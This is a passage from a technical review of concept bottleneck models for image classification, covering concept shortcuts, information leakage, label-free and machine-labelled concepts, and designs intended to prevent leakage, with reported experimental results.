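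Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, up to a reversible relabelling, and the label predictor undoes the relabelling and then applies the correct rule. They prove that training recovers such a model under four conditions:

- The input fully determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts fully determine the label.
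- The label predictor does not become more confident when the encoder is undecided between two sets of concepts that lead to different answers.
- The task and training data allow no deterministic joint shortcut, meaning one in which the encoder always gives the same concepts the same values and the label predictor always gives the same answer for them.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches the best possible fit to the labels. Its second condition rules out incomplete concept sets, which are common in practice. Whether the last condition holds depends on the task. Predicting the parity of the digits' sum allows many shortcuts, but predicting the sum itself allows none, because an encoder that merged 3 and 5 would get some sums wrong.

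The experiments agree with this. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for models that received no concept labels.

| Task | Labels, rule supplied | Concepts, rule supplied | Labels, rule learned | Concepts, rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Parity of the sum | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Scenes of 3D objects | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
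| Driving decisions | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

In the parity and 3D tasks, the models predicted the labels well from badly wrong concepts. The result from the driving task is weaker evidence of a shortcut because the models did not predict the labels well either.

### Remedies for shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues tried several remedies on the parity and 3D tasks. One required the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, so that merging digits would increase its loss. Another rewarded it for using all the concept values about equally often. A third, contrastive learning, trained it to give similar concepts to altered copies of the same image and different concepts to different images. Only contrastive learning reduced the merging of concepts, and even all three together did not make the concepts or the rule more accurate. Training on concept labels improved the results, but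 teaching the label predictor the correct rule on true concepts did not, since the encoder can take a shortcut even when the rule is right.

They also tested the model that had never seen an even digit followed by an odd one, and scored it on exactly those pairs.

| Supervision besides the final labels | Label score on familiar pairs | Label score on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
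| Correct rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With concept labels alone, the encoder learned to identify each digit, but nothing in training taught the label predictor how to handle the missing combination. Even with both kinds of supervision, the learned rule's own score averaged only 0.69 on the new pairs and varied widely between training runs.

### What alignment adds to accuracy

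The intended semantics allow any reversible relabelling. For example, an encoder can label every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, as long as the label predictor swaps them back. The swap doesn't affect the predicted sums, but it makes the concept values unusable for a person who reads them or for a goal defined in terms of them.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, propose a stricter standard called alignment. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the scene, such as an object's colour or size. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the model's concept values. If the person can tell from this which value goes with which knob, the knob's name can be transferred to the value. In symbols, each learned value $M_j$ must have the form

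$$M_j=\mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\,N_j\big)$$

Here $G_{\pi(j)}$ is the one property that $M_j$ tracks, $N_j$ is random noise and $\mu_j$ is the function that connects them. First, $M_j$ must not change when other properties change, as long as $G_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed. Second, the average of $M_j$ must either always rise or always fall as $G_{\pi(j)}$ increases.

Both conditions catch faults that concept accuracy can miss. In the encoder that computes "black tail" from the wings, turning the wing knob changes this value but turning the tail knob does not, so the person would name it "black wings". The parity encoder meets the first condition because each of its values depends on a single digit, but it fails the second because its value goes up and down as the digit rises from 0 to 9.

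Alignment also rules out leakage. Marconato and colleagues take a set of pictures of simple shapes in which the named concepts are shape and size. The label is whether the shape is near the top-right or the bottom-left corner, so true shape and size are useless for predicting it. They define leakage, Λ, as the improvement in the best possible prediction of the label, measured by average log-likelihood, when the predictor receives the learned concept values. It lies between two amounts of mutual information:

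$$I(M;Y)\le\Lambda\le I(G_{\text{other}};Y)$$

M stands for the learned values and $G_{\text{other}}$ for the properties that determine the label, here the position. If the concept values contain no information about position, as alignment requires, the leakage Λ is zero. The paper also argues the converse, that zero leakage means the values contain no information about the other properties, but the inequality it uses goes in the wrong direction. A "shape" value that also encodes colour would show no leakage on a label that depends only on position.

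Alignment depends on whose concepts the model's are compared with. Marconato and colleagues point out that a doctor and a patient use different concepts, and that the people who labelled a dataset may have meant something different by a name than the people who use the model. Their simplest definition of alignment assumes that the person's concepts can vary independently, but they relax this assumption for concepts that influence each other.

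### New data and new training runs

The synthetic images in SUB show known bird species with one attribute replaced by another. *CBM-Bench* tested six bottleneck models trained on CUB on these images. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and recognised that the old one was gone in 50% to 61%. *CBM-Bench* concludes that the models tend to memorise the list of attributes for each species. Some of the errors may come from the artificial look of the images.

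The corner task is another case where new data change the information a concept value contains. Encoders learned shape and size from pictures in which the object was always in the centre, so they had no chance to learn to ignore position. Marconato and colleagues attribute the leakage to this, and suggest detecting inputs unlike the training data and handling them separately.

Retraining can also change what a concept tracks. Heidemann and colleagues trained five encoders on the same traffic-sign data, changing only the random starting point. For the correlated concepts "number 1" and "number 2", erasing the 1 from a sign hardly affected either concept's value, while erasing the 2 changed both. The size of the change varied so much between encoders that some seemed to use neither digit.

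The network's structure also affects how well its outputs track the concepts they are named after. When cylinders and icospheres always appeared together in training, a single network for all six concepts was 70% accurate on cylinders and 74% on icospheres in the uncorrelated test. Using a separate network for each concept, trained on the same scenes and labels, raised accuracy on cylinders to 85% but lowered it on icospheres to 58%.

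## What changes when a machine chooses or labels the concepts?

Human concept labels are expensive. Crowdworkers marked 312 attributes on each of the 11,788 photographs in CUB, about 3.7 million answers in total. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so labelling them for 4,500 concepts would take nearly six billion answers. Many developers now use a language model to propose the concepts and a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, to score how well each concept matches each image.

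A classifier can be more accurate with a machine's concept scores than with human labels. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, used CLIP, a network that turns images and phrases into vectors and scores each match by how closely the vectors align. A classifier given human yes-or-no labels for the 312 bird attributes identified 47% of the birds, while one given CLIP's scores for human-designed attributes identified 53%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the human labels are noisier, but CLIP's scores are also continuous, so some of the gain may be leakage.

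### Label-free models, step by step

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet. The method starts from an ordinary trained image network and needs no concept labels.

1. GPT-3, a language model, lists concepts for each class. The researchers ask it for the features that matter most for recognising the class, the things people often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove long phrases, near-copies of class names, near-duplicates, and concepts that get low CLIP scores throughout the training images.
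2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept.
3. A new linear layer learns to turn the image network's features into values that follow CLIP's scores. The training standardises and cubes both sets of numbers before comparing them. A score three standard deviations above average becomes 27, while a score one standard deviation above stays at 1, so the images with the strongest scores count most. The researchers drop any concept whose values match CLIP's scores poorly on held-out images.
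4. A linear label predictor learns to predict the class from these values, using only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The finished model identified 74.3% of the birds in CUB, against 76.7% for the ordinary network, and was 72.0% accurate on ImageNet, against 76.1%.

In this method, GPT-3 supplies the concept names and CLIP determines which images each name applies to. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the filters cut the number of concepts from 177 to 142. They removed "legs" and "long legs" because CLIP's scores suggested that the training images contained neither, although the classes include deer and horses.

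People were involved only at the end, when Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowdworkers the ten images with the highest values for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts and asked whether the name described them. The workers agreed or strongly agreed in 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for neurons in the ordinary network that an automatic method had named. This check covers only each concept's highest values. A value could be highest for birds with red heads and still vary with something else among the thousands of birds without red heads.

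The researchers also ran GPT-3 a second time for ImageNet. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, but the concepts that explained the model's prediction for the same image could be quite different.

### Machine labels against human labels

Debole and colleagues tested how machine labelling affects the concepts. They gave every model the same human-chosen concept names and compared the machines' labels with human ones. CLIP's precision, the share of its "present" labels that matched the human labels, was 53% on CUB, 58% on the celebrity photographs of CelebA and 32% on Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes. They suspect that precision was low on Shapes3d because its scenes are too unlike the images the labelling networks learned from.

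The object detector Grounding DINO did much better on CUB, with 97% precision, and it found 90% of the concepts in the human labels. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) had introduced it as a source of concept labels in *VLG-CBM* because it has to locate each concept in the image.

Debole and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and applied their leakage score.

| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
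|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP (label-free model) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3d | Object detector | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Human | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | CLIP (label-free model) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | Object detector | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| CUB | CLIP (label-free model) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
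| CUB | Object detector | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The label-free model predicted the final label about as well as the human-labelled model on all three datasets, but its concepts were far less accurate. An AUC below 0.5 would normally mean that a model ranks cases without a concept above cases with it, so these figures are safer to use for comparing models than as measures of absolute accuracy.

Machine labels came with more leakage on CelebA and less on CUB. The low scores on CUB are only weak evidence that little information leaked, because the true concepts there already predict the species well and leave the score little room to rise.

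The way developers query a labelling model can also leak the image's class into the concept labels. Srivastava and colleagues ask the detector only about concepts that a language model proposed for the image's own class, and mark all other concepts as absent. A concept proposed for only one species can therefore be "present" only in photographs of that species. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced every concept in this method with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". The model still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy on CUB, using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they ran the detector for every concept on every image, accuracy fell substantially. Querying by class may also explain part of the detector's high agreement with the human labels on CUB, since majority voting gives all images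 of a species the same human labels.

### Why random words work

Yan and colleagues found that the names may hardly matter when there are many concepts. They compared attributes from GPT-3 with random phrases of one to five English words, scoring both with CLIP. The random phrases predicted bird species as well as GPT-3's attributes did with 512 concepts, but much worse with 64.

Meaningless concepts can work because the label predictor can combine their scores to recover the original information. Suppose an image network describes each picture by two numbers, a and b, and the best test for a cat is the size of 3a + b. If two meaningless concepts have the scores s₁ = a + b and s₂ = a − b, a label predictor can compute 2s₁ + s₂, which equals 3a + b. Any two concepts would work, as long as their scores are not multiples of each other. CLIP's vectors in this experiment had 512 numbers, so about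 512 random phrases can preserve everything in them.

Srivastava and colleagues proved how the error shrinks as concepts are added. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that works on d features and has weights w. A second linear classifier tries to reproduce its output from k random concepts, and its expected squared error is at most

$$E(k)\le\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{for }k<d,\qquad E(k)=0\quad\text{for }k\ge d$$

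Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, the bound falls to half its initial value at 256 concepts and to zero at 512. Accuracy can recover sooner, because a prediction is right whenever the correct class gets the highest score.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue that a label-free model can ignore what its concepts mean. One linear layer computes the concepts and another computes the label. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier. Such models were more than 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes, whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

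High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model uses its concepts as named. Mahinpei and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they used random cuts through pixel space as concepts. To test whether the names matter, a person can replace them with nonsense, retrain the model and check how far its accuracy falls.

### Splitting the bottleneck into a tree

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) tried to make random concepts less useful by replacing the single bottleneck with a tree of smaller ones. For a photograph of a cat, the first node uses its own concepts to choose between animals and vehicles, and later nodes narrow the choice. The model multiplies the probabilities along the path, so if it assigns 0.9 to "animal" and then 0.8 to "cat", the final probability of "cat" is 0.72.

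Their proposition assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes using d image features. In a single flat bottleneck, on the order of d random concepts are then enough to keep the classes separable with high probability. Each node in a tree uses only its own concepts and needs about that many, so a tree with m decision nodes needs on the order of m × d. With 512 features and four nodes, that suggests roughly 2,000 random concepts instead of 500, though the proposition gives only the rate of growth.

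The table compares accuracy using random phrases with accuracy using concepts that a language model proposed and an algorithm selected. Both designs had the same total number of concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
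| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

Meaningful concepts added less than two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the flat model, but 15 points in the tree. Even with random phrases, though, the tree was 76% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing, and it used an average of only 15 phrases per node. Useful accuracy evidently requires far fewer phrases than preserving all the information would.

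Some of the 15 points also come from how Wang and Paschke selected the concepts rather than from what the concepts mean. They kept the ones that best predicted the classes in the training data. When they instead picked at random from the meaningful candidates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81%, only about five points higher than with random phrases.

The tree keeps some absurd concepts out of a prediction. The flat model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a cat, whereas the tree reserves those concepts for vehicles. However, the tree model still relies on CLIP to determine whether a concept applies, and it listed "orange streaks" for a belted kingfisher that had none. Anyone looking at the photograph can catch that mistake, but even a correct list of concepts would not show that their values carry no other information.

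### A curved encoder and a test of the names

Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the concept encoder so that its two layers no longer reduce to one. With meaningful concepts, their model was 85% accurate on the 100 ImageNet classes. When random strings replaced those concepts, its accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, while the linear version lost almost no accuracy.

That still leaves accuracy at about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The non-linear step also may not force the model to use what the names mean. The encoder learns to copy a vision-language model's scores, which are linear functions of that model's image features. If the encoder copied the scores perfectly for enough varied random strings, it would pass on all of those features. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore occur because the scores for random strings are hard to copy. Tapli and colleagues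 say their final models still need testing for leakage.

They also propose a way to judge a concept set before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy. With a good set, a few concepts should score well above the rest, which gives a low entropy. If all 100 scored equally, the entropy would be ln 100 ≈ 4.61. On the ImageNet classes, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On CUB, the human attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, a much smaller gap. The test can flag an irrelevant vocabulary, but the scores come from a vision-language model, so it cannot detect when that model links a word to the wrong thing.

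A machine can also set the cutoff between "yes" and "no" for each concept. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a 2025 experiment on chest X-rays in which GPT-4o proposes the concepts, a medical version of CLIP scores the images, and a clustering algorithm divides each concept's scores into two groups. The boundary falls where the scores separate best, which may not be where a radiologist would draw it.

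### Naming after discovery

Developers can also find the concepts first and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions in CLIP's image features, then names each direction after the phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to it. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead names each direction by having a language model that accepts images summarise the pictures in which that direction is most active.

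De Santis and colleagues don't trust such names enough to use the directions as the bottleneck. They call a name "only a hypothesis" about what a direction represents, so they train a new concept layer:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts directions from a network already trained on the task.
2. GPT-4.1 sees ten images that activate a direction and ten that do not, and writes a short name.
3. GPT-4.1 labels the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, using the name and a grid of 25 strongly activating images as a reference.
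4. A concept layer learns from those labels, and a linear label predictor learns from the concept layer.

The available concepts come from the network's own features, and GPT-4.1's labels determine what each one means in the finished model. These labels are sometimes wrong. For skin lesions, some referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting in the example images had created faint artefacts that GPT-4.1 over-interpreted.

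De Santis and colleagues compared models in which, on average, five concepts accounted for 95% of the total contribution to each class score. On CUB, their model was 73.7% accurate, the label-free model 58.1%, and the ordinary network 76.7%. The real concept names did better than random words with three to five concepts, but about the same with ten or more.

The concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels with an AUC of 0.90 on CUB test images, so the labels are consistent enough to learn, though they may still be wrong. To check their accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to label 293 of CUB's original attributes and compared its answers with the crowdworkers'. The two agreed 66% of the time when GPT-4.1 had only the name and 69% when it also had reference images. Showing it one photograph at a time instead of 25 raised agreement to 74%, but for ImageNet this would increase the cost from $370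 to $9,250. Some of the disagreements are surely the crowdworkers' mistakes.

The newly discovered concepts have no human labels to compare with, but people could label a sample. Checking 25 photographs for each of the 278 bird concepts would take 6,950 judgements, a tiny fraction of the number CUB required. This would test whether GPT-4.1 applies a name as people do, but it would not show whether the concept layer relies on the named feature or on something that usually accompanies it. De Santis and colleagues say the field still has no systematic way to find that out.

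## Can a bottleneck be built that does not leak?

Accurate labels would not stop leakage, because a label determines what a concept value has to predict but does not limit what other information the value can carry. Several research groups have tried to add such a limit, and the simplest way is to pass on only 0s and 1s.

### Hard concepts that depend on one another

Hard models usually predict the final label less accurately than soft ones. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives two reasons: the concept set may be incomplete, and the usual encoder predicts each concept separately.

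Suppose every animal in a dataset has either fur or scales. For a blurred photograph, the encoder gives fur and scales a probability of 0.5 each. A hard model draws patterns of 0s and 1s, runs the label predictor on each pattern and averages the results. If it draws fur and scales independently, half of its patterns describe an animal with both or neither. A soft model avoids this problem because its label predictor can learn what two values of 0.5 mean together.

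Havasi and colleagues made the encoder autoregressive, which means that it predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the values already drawn:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_k p(c_k\mid x,\,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

If the model draws a 1 for fur, the probability of scales falls to 0, and if it draws a 0, that probability rises to 1. Every pattern now describes a possible animal. Because the two parts train independently, training does not reward them for developing a hidden code.

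They tested the design on birds and on hospital records. In the hospital task, the label is a score from 0 to 15 for how abnormal a patient's vital signs are, and the 22 concepts include "severe fever". In the concept columns, an example counts as correct only if every concept is right.

| Model | Patients, all concepts | Patients, label | Birds, all concepts | Birds, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
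| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, separate concepts | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model came within a point of the best soft model on birds and beat it on patients. Some of the hard models' success on birds, though, comes from their two-layer label predictor rather than from the 0s and 1s, since the soft models had only a linear predictor.

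The high concept score on birds also needs careful interpretation. Because of majority voting, a model that gets all 112 labels right has in effect identified the species. An autoregressive encoder can recognise the species from the image and the first few values, then fill in the rest. That would explain why its two scores on birds are almost the same.

The design also lets one correction change other concepts. If a person sets "scales" to 1, the model gives no weight to patterns in which it had already sampled fur. In both tasks, label accuracy rose as the researchers corrected more concepts, and the autoregressive model did best. However, it trains more slowly, taking 173 seconds for one pass through the hospital data, compared with 27 for the ordinary hard model.

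### What 0s and 1s can still carry

A single 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, but a bottleneck passes on many 0s and 1s. Eight bits are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and the bird models have 112 bits in their bottleneck.

The code can also be spread across so many concepts that no single one looks suspicious. Suppose a model has 892 concepts, and the encoder draws a 1 for each with a probability of 0.55 if the photograph was taken indoors and 0.45 if outdoors. Any one value identifies the setting only 55% of the time, but a label predictor that counts the 1s identifies it about 99.9% of the time.

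Joint training can reward the encoder for creating such a code. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a jointly trained design that passes on only 0s and 1s. The model draws the concept logits from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions that also captures how strongly the concepts vary together. In a comparison by Park, the version that predicts these relationships separately for each image identified 69.9% of the birds, while an ordinary hard model identified 67.3%. The per-image version needs 104 million parameters for 900 concepts, compared with 231,000 for the hard model.

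In Park's test with shuffled concept labels, a stochastic model reached 5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the ordinary hard model reached 1%, the same as guessing. The stochastic model's 0s and 1s must therefore have carried some information about the class. The evidence is modest because it comes from three runs with a spread of 1.9 points.

### Typical combinations of concepts

Park's own Latent Class model, from November 2026, represents the relationships between concepts with a set of hidden classes. Each hidden class stands for a typical combination, such as black wings with a black body. The encoder estimates how likely each hidden class k is for an image, and then predicts the concepts separately within each class:

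$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_k \pi_k(x)\prod_j p(c_j\mid k,x)$$

Park illustrates this with portraits in which earrings and necklaces tend to go with a "dressed-up" appearance. If "dressed-up" and "casual" are equally likely, and each item has a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second, the probability of a necklace is 0.5. Once a person confirms earrings, the probability of "dressed-up" rises to 0.9 and that of a necklace to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This update is exact and takes a few multiplications, whereas the stochastic model requires solving an optimisation problem for each image.

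The Latent Class model identified 72.4% of the birds, more than the stochastic model and the soft model (67.5%). After five corrections, its accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for the ordinary hard model. The voted labels probably help here too. The bird model has 200 hidden classes, as many as there are species, and training starts by grouping images with similar concept labels. But some hidden classes mix species that look alike, such as several kinds of black bird.

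In Park's shuffling test for leakage on CIFAR-100, the Latent Class model's accuracy stayed at chance. Park's other leakage test, a full intervention, raised accuracy for the Latent Class, hard and stochastic models but sharply lowered it for the label-free model.

A full intervention can miss leakage in this design. Training includes a loss that fits the label predictor to true concepts, so the model should do well when given true concepts even if its own concept values carry extra information.

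Another of Park's experiments leaves it unclear whether the bottleneck leaks. On CIFAR-10, reducing the weight on the concept loss from 3 to 0.1 raised label accuracy from 69.3% to 75.0%, while concept accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.1%. The encoder may have become better at predicting the concepts that matter most for the label, or it may have started to pass on extra information through its mistakes.

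### A penalty on everything except the concept

Developers can penalise extra information in a concept value instead of restricting the value's form. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that ordinary training requires a value to contain its concept but does not require it to exclude other information.

Write $Z_j$ for the learned value of concept j, $C_j$ for its true label and X for the input. The information that the value carries about the input has two parts:

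$$I(Z_j;X)=I(Z_j;C_j)+I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$$

The first part is information about the concept label, and the second is everything else. The concept loss rewards the encoder for increasing the first part, but nothing in ordinary training reduces the second. A value that encoded the whole photograph would satisfy the concept loss, as long as the concept could be read from it.

A minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty on the second part. If a value contains only its concept, then someone who knows the concept label can predict the value as well as someone who has the whole image. The second part equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions of the value, p(z_j|x) for a particular image and p(z_j|c_j) for all images with the same label. The latter is hard to compute, so Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution, q(z_j|c_j). This gives

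$$\mathbb E\big[D_{KL}(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j))\big]=I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)+\mathbb E\big[D_{KL}(p(z_j|c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j))\big]$$

The left side is the penalty. The last term cannot be negative, so the penalty is at least as large as the extra information. If training brings the penalty to zero, the extra information is zero too.

If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, the penalty becomes the squared distance between the encoder's output and a target set by the label, which is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". If two crows have values of 2.2 and 4.6 for "black wings", the penalty pulls both towards 3.

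Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. Otherwise, an encoder could shrink the difference between two values and the label predictor could magnify it again. With the noise, a label predictor that had to tell 2.95 from 3.05 would be right only 52% of the time.

The penalty also works for quantities, with a target of three times the labelled value. A developer could therefore apply the penalty to c_diamond. The condition I(Z_j;X|C_j) = 0 is close to the requirement that c_diamond track nothing except the amount of diamond, but the penalty uses the labels in the training data, not the diamonds themselves.

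To test the design, Almudévar and colleagues left some useful features out of the concept set. In MPI3D, which shows objects held by a robot arm, the label was the object's shape and the missing feature was the arm's horizontal position. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about the missing features that the learned concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts removed.

| Dataset | Leakage: no penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Label accuracy: no penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
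|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, a strong penalty removed the measured leakage and most of the accuracy. The autoregressive hard model scored 24.2% and 29.7% on the same tasks, so these figures are probably close to what the named concepts allow.

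The penalty worked much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strong version reduced the 18.5 points of leakage by less than one point. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when images vary a lot.

Even a small remaining leak can raise accuracy substantially. On Shapes3D, the model with a weak penalty had a leakage score of only 2.5%, yet its accuracy was 100%, about 70 points above what seems achievable from the concepts alone.

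The penalty worked better on features that were irrelevant to the label. An ordinary bottleneck's values removed 7% of the uncertainty about such features on MPI3D and 21% on Shapes3D, although this information did not help the model. Even a weak penalty reduced both figures to zero. The penalty had little effect on concept accuracy, which on birds was 96.3% without it and 95.8% with the strong version.

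Almudévar and colleagues also report that hard models leak about as much as ordinary ones, with a leakage score of 28.2% for the autoregressive model on MPI3D. They measured leakage before the model converted its values to 0s and 1s, so the label predictor never received most of the leaked information. But that information would still affect a goal defined on the unconverted values.

### Averaging, rejecting and isolating

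Hard values cannot show uncertainty. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to preserve uncertainty without leakage. They run the encoder many times on the same input, switching off a random set of neurons each time, then round each output to 0 or 1 and average the results. If nine runs out of ten give a 1, the value is 0.9. A clear case gives the same answer in every run, so its distance from the decision boundary no longer affects the value.

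In a repeat of the test in which the concepts are two digits that never appear, ordinary soft values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 67% accuracy. Averages of rounded values did so with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Averaging without rounding gave 65%.

In an artificial dataset, one class consisted of points whose concept could not be determined. Ordinary hard values predicted the class with 52% accuracy, and averaged values with 95%. This is leakage as defined here, because the true concept label is almost useless for predicting the class in that dataset, so the averaged value must contain information that the label does not. Lockhart and colleagues count the higher accuracy as a benefit. They tested only small networks on digits and artificial points.

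Another approach is to reject unfamiliar inputs. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) combines a bottleneck with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then redraws it from those numbers. The label predictor receives only the numbers that stand for named concepts. The model rejects an image if its numbers are too far from those of every training class or if the redrawn image is too inaccurate. The researchers set these limits so that about 95% of the training images pass.

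In one test, an ordinary bottleneck and a GlanceNet were trained on 4s and 5s and then used to classify other digits as odd or even. The leakage score runs from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck scored 28%. The GlanceNet scored 2%, because it rejected about 85% of the images and guessed their labels at random. Without the rejection step, its score rose to about 30%. The concept values therefore still contained the extra information, and the model avoided using it only by rejecting images. Rejection also can't prevent leakage on familiar images.

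On familiar images, GlanceNets were about as accurate as ordinary bottlenecks in 14 of 15 comparisons. The method assumes that the named properties can vary independently, although it also worked in the digit test, where they cannot. Marconato and colleagues (2023) call the number of concept labels the method needs a major downside.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) lets some information leak but shows where. Ragkousis and Parbhoo first fit a decision tree to the true concept values, which are 0 or 1. The tree sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions until it can't usefully divide a group further. They then check whether the soft values of the concepts already used can divide that group. If so, they add a branch, and the reduction in uncertainty about the label measures the leakage there in bits.

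For example, the available concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extra branch separates them by whether the predicted probability of a solid breast pattern is below 70%. Anyone reading the tree can see that this answer depends on a probability and can ignore the branch.

With 45 of the bird concepts, the hard tree was 46.5% accurate, the tree with extra branches 47.4%, and a tree that used soft values throughout 55.6%. The method protects less against leakage when the encoder has been trained jointly with a label predictor. With joint training, extra branches raised accuracy from 47% to 83% on digits described by length, thickness and similar properties. In one group, a single split provided 0.97 bits of information about the label.

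### Missing concepts and wrong labels

None of these restrictions can supply a concept that nobody has named. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score to show how much is missing:

$$\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

The score is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. If the concepts carry three bits and the concepts and image together carry four, the score is 0.75. It can be estimated by adding a side channel of unlabelled 0s and 1s and comparing predictions with and without it. With some bird concepts removed, the side channel brought a hard model up to the accuracy of a jointly trained soft model, but without it the hard model's accuracy fell back to that of a strict bottleneck.

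Preventing leakage doesn't correct wrong labels either. If the voted label is "black wings" for a crow whose wings are hidden, the minimal model's penalty pulls the value towards 3. This rewards the encoder for outputting the species' label rather than what the image shows, and an encoder that does so has no measured leakage.

The table compares the designs. The accuracy figures come from different experiments, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

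| Design | What it assumes | Effect on accuracy | What can still pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive hard model | The concepts are complete, and the two parts train separately | Birds: 81.7%, against 82.7% for the best soft model | Patterns across many concepts, including recalled species lists |
| Stochastic model | A normal distribution describes how concepts vary together | Birds: 69.9%, against 67.5% for a soft model | A code spread over jointly trained 0s and 1s |
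| Latent Class model | Concepts are independent within each hidden class for a given image | Birds: 72.4%, against 67.5% for a soft model | Possibly a similar code, though the shuffling test found none |
| Minimal model | The labels are right, and the encoder can meet the penalty | Birds: 73.5% with a strong penalty, against 77.6% without | Most of the original leakage on varied photographs |
| Averaged rounded values | Variation between runs reflects real uncertainty | Not measured on realistic images | Anything that makes a concept uncertain |
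| GlanceNet | Named properties vary independently, and leakage comes from unfamiliar inputs | Similar on familiar images, but no answer for rejected ones | Leakage on images that it accepts |
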